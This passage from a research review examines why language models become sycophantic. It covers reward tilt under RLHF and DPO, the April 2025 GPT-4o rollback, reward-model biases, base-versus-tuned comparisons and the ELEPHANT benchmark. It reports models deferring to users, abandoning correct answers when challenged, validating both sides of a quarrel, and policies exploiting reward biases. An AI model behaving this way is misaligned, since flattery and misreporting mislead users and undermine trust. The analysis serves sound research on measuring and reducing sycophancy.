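Shapira and colleagues prove this with a construction that a numerical example can illustrate. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 and correcting answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 3. The tilt favours agreement by 0.97. A model that starts at 30% agreement rises to about 49% at β = 1, but falls to about 0.2% at β = 0.2, because the rare excellent corrections receive nearly all the probability. A few very persuasive sycophantic answers could have the opposite effect.

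### Tracing the tilt to the comparisons

The paper then examines which comparisons create a tilt. In a Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is the log odds that people prefer one to the other. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the tilt is therefore the log odds that people choose the agreeing answer, averaged across all pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If people chose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time for every such pair, the tilt would be 0.5. Comparisons between two agreeing answers can teach the reward model which is better written, but they do not affect whether agreement scores higher than correction.

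The tilt can be negative even when people choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible, and people choose each of them over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is absurd, and they choose it 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the tilt is −0.09 because it averages the log odds, which are strongly negative for the absurd answer.

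The weak-optimisation formula predicts that agreement will fall in this case. But if all corrections score the same, agreement rises under the full formula at any β of 10 or below, because optimisation discards the absurd answers and keeps the plausible ones. At β = 0.1, a model that starts at 30% agreement ends at about 96%. Developers usually set β far below 10, so the average gap can be misleading at the settings used in practice.

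The link also weakens when human choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that the tilt is positive if the average log odds are large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that data collected this way make models more sycophantic than data from independent raters, but they don't test this.

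Either way, the preference can be for whatever view the user holds, rather than for one side of a debate. Unlike the narrowing view, this gives a reason why a model would learn the rule "agree with the user" from data that cover both sides of an issue.

### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt on factual questions from a test set that Sharma and colleagues released. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put facts first. The researchers scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

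The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar across three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the result supports a bias towards agreement on a large minority of prompts, not a general preference for it.

The exact share is uncertain because the two instructions produce answers that differ in style as well as position. An agreeing answer may score well for its encouraging tone, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. Some prompts also don't test a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer.

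The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to a separate supervised model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt, as predicted. They used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers, so this result partly follows from the method. But it also shows that a tilt measured on answers written under instruction carries over to answers that another model gives on its own.

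Shapira and colleagues gave PPO much less attention. They compared the supervised model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with a checkpoint that other developers had trained from it using a variant of PPO. The PPO checkpoint was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish that the reward used to train the checkpoint had the same tilt as the public reward models.

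Strong optimisation can raise overall agreement even if the reward favours correction on most prompts. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, and the reward favours agreement by 0.2 on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.2 on the rest. At β = 1, overall agreement falls slightly, to 29%. At β = 0.05 it rises to 34%, because the rise to 96% on the first group outweighs the fall to less than 1% on the second. The average changes much less than agreement within either group.

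The theory describes the exact optimum for each prompt, with a reward model trained on unlimited data. PPO learns from samples, stops before the optimum and adjusts the same parameters for all prompts, so it could increase agreement even on prompts where the reward is neutral or slightly against it. Running PPO from the same model with rewards that differ only in whether they tilt towards or away from agreement would test this directly, but neither Shapira and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues did so.

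### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case in which a developer blamed its reward signals for sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the weight given to each signal shapes the result. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

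Reweighting reward signals can reverse the effect of training on a model's behaviour, even if the signals themselves don't change. Suppose the primary signal scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than correction. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the total is 0.06 higher for correction. If they make up 45%, it is 0.06 higher for agreement. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts at 30% agreement, the 30% weight lowers agreement to 19% and the 45% weight raises it to 44%.

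With user ratings, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes the bias worse. A user who believes a false claim may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it, and has more reason to do so than an independent rater.

OpenAI's checks before the launch relied partly on the same kind of preference. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well. None of the evaluations used in the launch decision measured sycophancy.

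The episode supports the claim that a change in reward can make a model more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that user ratings were the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an "early assessment". Neither account includes measurements of sycophancy before and after the changes, or separate results for each one. There is also no mention of diversity or PPO in either account, so the episode can't show whether narrowing contributed.

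### Reward models still favour agreement

This bias is weaker in newer reward models but still present. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing, so an inability to identify the correct answer can't explain the errors. The table shows how often each reward model then favoured the user's suggestion.

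| Reward model | When the user is wrong | When the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favoured the suggestion about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Skywork-Llama-8B led a widely used ranking of reward models at the time, but a wrong suggestion still changed its result on nearly a third of the questions it otherwise got right.

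Skywork-Qwen-8B was much less sycophantic than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which went through the same training process. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, larger reward models did no better than smaller ones, but those models also differed in architecture and training data. A larger reward model may therefore be less sycophantic than a smaller one from the same family, but not necessarily less than a smaller one from another family.

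Fein and colleagues also tried to remove several biases from the reward models' internal activity. For each bias, they computed the average difference in activity between two sets of examples, such as hedged and unhedged answers, and subtracted the component of the activity in the direction of that difference. This reduced the biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. For sycophancy, the method couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems, so agreement and correctness seem to be entangled in these reward models.

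Other biases may add to sycophancy indirectly. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Tactful assistants often hedge when they correct someone, so a penalty for hedging could make their corrections score below confident agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2026 work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit only one of two biases, length or sycophancy, also became worse on the other. Training might therefore increase sycophancy even where the comparisons contain little direct preference for agreement.

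These studies give stronger evidence that the reward is biased than that this bias affects assistants. Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies with the reward models they tested, and they note that the starting model, the algorithm and the sampling method may also matter.

### What the strength of optimisation still decides

On this view, the strength of optimisation still matters. The reward sets the direction in which the model moves and β sets how far, so a slight preference for agreement might go unnoticed without strong optimisation.

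Weakening the optimisation therefore limits the rise in agreement on prompts where the reward favours agreement, but it also limits the fall in agreement where the reward favours correction. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Changing the reward only on the prompts where it favours agreement would avoid this loss.

The starting model also matters, because optimisation only reweights the answers that model already gives. Yao, Parihar and colleagues note in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that early measurements found sycophancy even in pretrained models.

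Narrowing can also make sycophancy harder to undo. Suppose developers fix the reward so that it favours correction by 0.5, then retrain at β = 0.5 with the current model as the new reference. A model that agrees 30% of the time drops to 14%, but one that agrees 98% of the time drops only to 96%. The biased reward caused the second model's sycophancy, but its lack of correcting answers slows its recovery.

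On this view, PPO has no special role. DPO and best-of-N should push a model in the same direction as PPO, though not necessarily as far, if they start from the same answers and use the same preferences. PPO would have a distinct effect only if it moved models further than other methods do, or if its departures from the optimum consistently favoured agreeing with the user.

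## The view that narrowing and sycophancy are separate effects

On this view, the same training can narrow a model's answers and make it more sycophantic without either effect causing the other. The best evidence comes from open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. In Tülu 3, preference training made the model more certain of its answers but less likely to drop them when a user objected. In Olmo 2, it made the model both more certain and more likely to drop its answers. These studies measured certainty on multiple-choice questions, which only roughly indicates how varied a model's writing is.

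### The dispute over base models

If models are sycophantic before preference training, the narrowing that comes with that training can't be the only cause. Early studies disagreed about whether they are. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues tested in 2022 whether models agreed with a user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and research. Large pretrained models already did, and RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion or more parameters. Sycophancy increased with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

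The same year, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist reran Perez and colleagues' questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy at any size, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

All three tests stated the user's view in the same prompt as the question. Other studies had the user object after the model answered, and mostly reported how often answers changed. That rate depends on both how strongly the user's message affects the model and how certain the model was beforehand.

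### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues measured these two quantities separately. They used multiple-choice questions so that they could take the probability of each lettered option directly from the model. For a model's own answer and a different answer suggested by someone else, they define:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

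The gap without the suggestion measures how strongly the model favors its answer, and the push measures how much the suggestion reduces that gap. Both are in log odds, so each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's first choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 70% (log odds of 0.85), and a tuned model gives it 98% (log odds of 3.9). A user then suggests the wrong answer, which lowers the correct answer's log odds by the same amount, 2, in both models. The base model's probability for the correct answer drops to 24%, so it switches to the wrong answer. The tuned model's probability drops only to 87%, so it keeps the correct one.

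The same thing happens to flip rates. In the next example, both models answer five questions correctly, and training has tripled every gap.

| Model | Gaps on the five questions | Push | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Tuned | 1.5, 3, 4.5, 7.5, 12 | 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Tuned, pushed harder | 1.5, 3, 4.5, 7.5, 12 | 4 | 2 of 5 |

In the last row, the suggestion moves the tuned model twice as far as it moves the base model, yet the tuned model flips less often.

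Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Tülu 3 (an open training recipe that starts from Llama 3.1's base model). The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA and the factual questions that Sharma and colleagues released. Each question appeared once on its own and 80 times with an added sentence that named one of the answer options. Some of these sentences gave the user's opinion, and others gave the opinion of a professor or an unreliable stranger.

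Post-training multiplied the typical gap by two to twenty, depending on the lineage and the questions. MMLU scores changed by only a few points, so the models became much more certain but not much more accurate. Within each model, the push from "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the gap varied several-fold. Flip rates therefore depended mostly on the gap. The released models flipped less often than their base models, although the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

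*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found much the same across 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning raised the median gap by 10.75 units and cut the flip rate on the same questions from 23.3% to 16.3%. Tuned models were about as easy to move as base models when measured against the spread of each model's own gaps. The tuned version resisted better in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions were small models, with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

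These results count against the simplest version of the narrowing view. Other things being equal, a model is harder to talk out of an answer when it puts more of its probability on that answer. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident might therefore weaken its resistance to false claims, though they didn't test this.

### Claims in the prompt

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested already gave some claims more weight than others. A user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than one who offered a guess, and a professor usually moved them more than a stranger who was nearly always wrong. They checked ten such comparisons in each lineage and question set, and the released model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases.

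Part of the models' shift toward a suggested answer is unrelated to deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no endorsement, but it moved the models at least half as far as a professor's statement did, and sometimes just as far. De Marez and colleagues attribute flips to endorsement because prompts that described the user or offered a reward without suggesting an answer caused almost none. But those prompts didn't mention an option either, so the comparison can't separate the effect of endorsing an answer from the effect of mentioning it.

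In the base models, the user's opinion raised the log-odds of an answer by about one unit more than a bare mention did. After post-training, a professor's or user's claim raised them by two to four units more than a mention in Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which multiplies the odds by 7 to 55. The difference stayed about the same in the Llama 3.1 models. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. The ranking of sources fits that conclusion well, but in three of the five lineages most of the deference to a credible source developed during post-training.

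Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, nearly reach the opposite conclusion. They tested base and instruction-tuned models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion, examples with wrong answers, or a fabricated earlier reply from the assistant. Four of the five base models almost never switched to the answer the cue pointed to. In Olmo 2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

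Their base models may have had trouble with the format of the test. A pair of prompts, one with the cue and one without, counted only if the model answered correctly without the cue and, with it, either kept that answer or switched to the one the cue suggested. Mistral's tuned model had 11,290 pairs that counted and its base model only 1,437, although Yao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 58% on MMLU for both. Gupta and colleagues note that without an instruction template, base models rarely gave a readable answer to one type of cue.

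They also compare the number of flips, which exaggerates the difference. Mistral's base model flipped 1.7% as many times as the tuned one, but it flipped on about 7% of its usable pairs, compared with about 50% for the tuned one. That is still a large difference, and it conflicts with the results of both Yao and colleagues and De Marez and colleagues, who found that base models flip more often than most tuned ones. The evidence from those two studies seems stronger on this point, because Yao and colleagues checked that the letters their models wrote matched the probabilities, and De Marez and colleagues compared each pair of models on questions that both had answered correctly.

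Qwen2.5 was the only base model Gupta and colleagues tested that flipped more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Behaviors from post-training may have entered the base model that way, although Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this. Recent base models may therefore not be a clean baseline for measuring the effects of post-training.

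Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity, and these results agree better with those of Yao and colleagues. They used a base model's activity to predict which cues would sway its tuned version, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a user's suggested answer, the score was 0.70 with the suggestion in the prompt and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, the average score was 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. The base models' activity therefore reflected a user's suggestion to some degree, but hardly reflected the other cues.

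Traces of sycophancy may appear even earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In Olmo 3, these directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and researchers could still use them to steer the finished assistant. According to Yao and colleagues, sycophancy is one of the traits. But a model can represent sycophancy internally without behaving sycophantically, since it needs some such representation just to continue a novel in which a courtier flatters a king.

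### Objections after an answer

Yao and colleagues next let each model answer a question and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. The base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral mostly kept their correct answers. When these were sorted into five groups by firmness, the models gave up at most 20% of any group and almost none of the firmest, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more of its less firmly held answers. Olmo 2's base model has no result on this test because it stopped replying with a letter.

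Every model gave way more often after post-training. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers, and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of them. Even among their most firmly held answers, the models gave up between 6% and 52%. Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training creates this behaviour rather than merely amplifying it, because the base models show so little of it.

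However, Yao and colleagues cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) for the finding that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters give up their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. Their own base models also gave way more on Sharma and colleagues' two-option questions. Researchers set up conversations with base models in different ways, and a model trained only to continue text may predict a correction after an objection. "Largely absent from base models" holds for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in this test but may not for smaller ones.

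Objections that named another answer had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X" after the model had answered, the post-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Placing the same sentence before the question made them switch on only 12–52%. High certainty often did not prevent switching. Olmo 2 switched on all of its most certain answers at every post-training stage, Llama 3.1 and Mistral on nearly all of theirs, and Qwen2.5 on only about a quarter. Among the base models, Mistral kept its most certain answers, but Llama 3.1 switched about half the time regardless of certainty.

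Yao and colleagues explain the old dispute by the difference between the two situations. Perez and Wei measured agreement with a claim in the prompt, which base models show, while other researchers measured giving way in conversation, which mostly appears later in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because nostalgebraist used the same kind of test as Perez and got a different result. The two companies' base models probably differed in some way that affected the test results.

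### Firmness and giving way in Tülu 3 and Olmo 2

Released checkpoints are available for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training, so researchers can check whether firmness and giving way change together.

Narrowing and sycophancy moved in opposite directions in Tülu 3. From SFT to DPO, the model's gaps grew, but it gave up fewer correct answers to a bare objection in every firmness group. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline with other questions and a wider range of objections. Tülu 3 gave up 11.4% of its correct answers after SFT, 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% at the end of training.

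Olmo 2 became firmer and also gave way more readily at each stage from SFT to the final model. DPO made both models firmer, but it made Olmo 2 give way more readily and the other model less readily. Firmness alone therefore doesn't predict whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic. In both lineages the relevant change happened between SFT and DPO, so neither result depends on PPO.

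The firmness groups only partly control for firmness. Yao and colleagues divided each model's questions into fifths separately, so the loosest fifth after DPO is firmer than the loosest fifth after SFT. Some of the decline in giving way in Tülu 3 may therefore reflect its larger gaps. That wouldn't support the view that narrowing causes sycophancy, because it would mean that greater certainty made the model less likely to give way. In Olmo 2, giving way increased despite the larger gaps.

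A defender of the narrowing view could reply that firmness measures the wrong distribution, because it describes the model's first answer and the collapse may affect how the model responds to an objection. When a user named an alternative, Olmo 2 switched its answer on every one of the questions it had answered most firmly, and a response that never varies looks a lot like collapse onto a rule. But Tülu 3's first answers became more concentrated while the model came to resist objections more often. If narrowing can happen in one part of a conversation and not in another, a general loss of variety doesn't predict sycophancy, and something else must explain why Olmo 2 learned the rule and Tülu 3 moved away from it.

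Firmness is also a limited measure of narrowing. On a two-option question, raising the gap from 0.85 to 3.9 cuts the entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.14, so a firmer model has a narrower distribution over the letters, but this isn't mode collapse if the favoured letter is correct. A model can also put nearly all its probability on one letter and still explain the choice in 16 different ways, or split its probability between two letters and write every explanation to the same template. To separate sycophancy from mode collapse properly, researchers would need to measure the variety of open-ended answers at the same stages.

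The results may not carry over to larger models or to longer exchanges. Yao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion. Post-training made these models firmer too, and a claim in the prompt shifted them about as much as it shifted smaller ones. But they compared only base and finished models on a single set of questions, which can't show whether the contrast between Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 would reappear at that size. They didn't test models that reason at length before answering.

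### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Blank and colleagues ask why DPO makes some models give in to objections more often. They tested 49 models on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model had initially answered correctly, using 11 objections that didn't name another answer, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." Olmo 3's instruction-following model gave up 12.5% of its correct answers after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

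The preference data contain almost nothing that resembles this test. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. A search for users correcting a fact found 11 examples out of roughly 260,000, and the assistant didn't give up a correct answer to please the user in any of them.

The preferred answers weren't more agreeable than the rejected ones either. About 6% of each group agreed with a view the user had expressed, as classified by a language model. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, it was preferred 87.3% of the time if the premise was true, but only 10.6% of the time if it was false. A reward fitted to such comparisons should favour correcting the user, yet the model trained on them deferred to users more often.

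The source seems to be the models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed the larger model's answers would be better, so no one judged these pairs individually. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the unjudged pairs alone raised the rate of giving way from 12.5% to 38%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised it to 21%.

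DPO's objective suggests how this could happen. If teacher C writes every preferred answer and teacher R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the pairs is:

r(y) = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

DPO then makes the student more likely to produce whatever C produces more often than R, including features unrelated to quality. On the objection test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. The training pairs contain hardly any objections, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the student will learn this difference. It would have to learn it from how the two teachers answer other prompts.

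Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training 15 students on the same prompts with different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the students gave way. The table shows six of the students, all of which started from the SFT checkpoint, whose rate was 12.5%.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Teachers' rates of giving way | Student's rate |
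|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Olmo-2-7B | Olmo-2-32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Olmo-2-32B | Olmo-2-7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% |

The first four rows fit the explanation. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers from the first pair of teachers turned a large increase into a drop to almost zero, with the same prompts, answers and algorithm. The Olmo teachers help to rule out size as the only cause, because the smaller Olmo teacher gives in more often and the student followed it.

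The last two rows don't fit. Qwen3-14B gives way slightly less than Qwen3-4B, but preferring its answers doubled the student's rate of giving way, while preferring Qwen3-4B's answers halved it. Some other difference between larger and smaller Qwen models must also matter. Students of a more capable teacher may learn to respond more closely to what the user has just said, including objections.

The signal also seems to be spread thinly across the data, so deleting a few bad examples wouldn't solve the problem. Blank and colleagues used a method that traces behaviour back to training data to flag the pairs most responsible, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect on the student. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen teachers raised the rate only to 14%, but 75,000 pairs raised it to 31%, about the level of the released DPO checkpoint.

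Methods other than DPO also transfer the behaviour. Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT checkpoint with six other objectives that contrast preferred and rejected answers, and the models gave way between 32% and 45% of the time. The 45% figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's replies to objections contained no readable answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to 21%, a little under half of DPO's effect. The learning rate varied between methods, so small differences between them mean little.

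Results from Tülu 3 confirm that the preference data determine whether DPO raises or lowers sycophancy. Its developers used pairs judged by GPT, and DPO lowered the model's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in those pairs with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint, the rate rose to 27%.

This supports the second view to the extent that the preference data determined the direction. But it also shows that the data can make a model more sycophantic even if no one preferred agreement. A reward tilt measured on the training pairs would have favoured correction. No one measured the tilt on conversations with objections, where DPO's implicit reward may well favour giving way.

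### The two timelines in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of the same three Olmo 3 checkpoints on which Blank and colleagues tested objections. The table shows both sets of results, with diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Instruct | Diversity left | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62% | 12.5% |
| DPO | 39% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34% | 33.0% |

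Most of the change in both columns after SFT comes from DPO. The narrowing view predicts this, but two separate effects of the same training stage would produce the same pattern. There are also only two steps to compare, so two unrelated quantities that each changed mainly at one step would have an even chance of changing at the same one.

The earlier stages fit the narrowing view less well. SFT removed more diversity than the two later stages combined, but the resulting model gave up only one correct answer in eight. Blank and colleagues didn't test the base model, so the change during SFT is unknown, but SFT can't have raised this rate by more than 12.5 points. If lost diversity translated directly into sycophancy, SFT should have had a larger effect than the later stages.

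The stage at which sycophancy appears depends on the kind of objection, however. When the user named a wrong answer, Olmo 3 switched to it 97.5% of the time after SFT, 96.7% after DPO and 94.5% after reinforcement learning. This kind of sycophancy was nearly complete before DPO began, then declined slightly while diversity kept falling. The student that gave way to only 0.6% of the bare objections still switched 82% of the time when the user named an answer. The claim that sycophancy emerges at DPO therefore holds for bare objections in Olmo 3, but not for sycophancy in general.

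Blank and colleagues' students would allow a much better test than the shared stage does. The two that learned from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, with the labels in opposite orders, ended up giving way at rates of 38.1% and 0.6%. If both lost about the same amount of diversity, narrowing couldn't explain that difference. Both may well have narrowed, because DPO sharpens whatever preference it learns, but Blank and colleagues didn't measure the diversity of either student. The comparison would also need care, because the second student became worse at answering in general. It scored 39% on the full MMLU test, compared with 56% for the SFT checkpoint, mainly because a fifth of its replies contained no readable answer.

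## Whether these models create echo chambers

For a single user, the evidence points to sycophancy as the source of any echo chamber. Assistants often tell people on opposite sides of a quarrel that each is right, and people who get such answers become more sure of themselves. Across a population, the narrowing of model outputs matters more, but it gives people the same answer whatever they think, which is closer to the opposite of an echo chamber. The evidence on feedback loops that build over time comes mostly from mathematical models and simulations.

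### Both sides of the same quarrel

A test for mirroring has to ask a model the same question from opposite sides. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the poster not at fault and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's side. The model being tested then had to label each narrator either at fault or not at fault. If it cleared both, the pair counted as "moral sycophancy".

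The 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs on average, but they differed widely.

| Model | Pairs in which it cleared both narrators |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% |

The benchmark also compares models' free-form advice with people's answers to the same 3,027 questions. Models offered emotional validation in 72% of answers (22% for people), avoided giving direct guidance in 84% (21% for people) and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% (60% for people). Some of this may be politeness, but it is harder to defend in responses to 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. On those posts, models still scored an average of 46 percentage points higher than people across the three measures.

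Cheng and colleagues looked for a source of sycophancy in preference data. In pairs of answers to 1,445 advice questions, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred answers were also slightly more indirect. Optimisation can enlarge small gaps like these, so they fit the view that biased preferences drive sycophancy. The results for framing fit this view less well. Preferred answers accepted the user's framing no more often than rejected ones, yet models accept it far more often than people do. This may be due to something other than raters' choices, such as a tendency to continue from the prompt's assumptions.

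### What clearing both sides means

The moral sycophancy score depends on which verdict a model gives, so a model with no variety in its verdicts can score at either extreme. It would score 100% if it always answered "not at fault" and zero if it always answered "at fault."

The score also mixes deference to the user with leniency. If a model judges that neither person did much wrong, it has to clear both, because it has only two labels. Each narrator tells only their own side, and a fair judge who heard nothing else might well believe it.

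One test suggests that these other explanations matter. The researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. If the models had mainly been favoring the user, the rate should have dropped sharply. It fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. Much of the 48% probably reflects one-sided accounts and a tendency to avoid blaming anyone. The effect on users is much the same, though, because both parties to a quarrel are told they did nothing wrong.

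The retold stories are another source of error. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the retellings had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

Newer models behave similarly, but the rates depend on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four chatbots 1,000 pairs of stories through the consumer websites and the programming interfaces (APIs) that researchers normally use. ChatGPT cleared both narrators of blame 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the API. DeepSeek did so more often through the API (82%) than on its website (43%).

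With the benchmark's four measures pooled, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic on their websites than through their APIs, although Gemini accepted the user's framing slightly less often on its website. The websites add their own instructions, safety filters and sometimes memory, but Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these, if any, was responsible. Differences this large mean that preference training alone doesn't determine how much a product mirrors its users, and that API tests are a risky guide to what the public sees.

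Klem and Peters also submitted every story three times in separate website conversations. For 91% of the pairs, the models either cleared both narrators in all three attempts or never did. If each attempt had a 50% chance of clearing both, only 25% of the pairs would have been this consistent. The models' verdicts were therefore stable across attempts, yet in many pairs they still changed sides when the narrator did, as in the two-user example.

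### How agreement changes people

An assistant that agrees with its users creates an echo chamber only if the agreement affects what they think or whom they listen to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested for such effects in two preregistered experiments about personal conflicts.

In the first experiment, 804 people each read about a conflict in which the forum had judged the narrator to be wrong, and imagined being the narrator. They then read an AI answer that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a live chatbot. The researchers had modified the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial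 models do.

Afterwards, participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the sycophantic answers changed these ratings compared with the other version.

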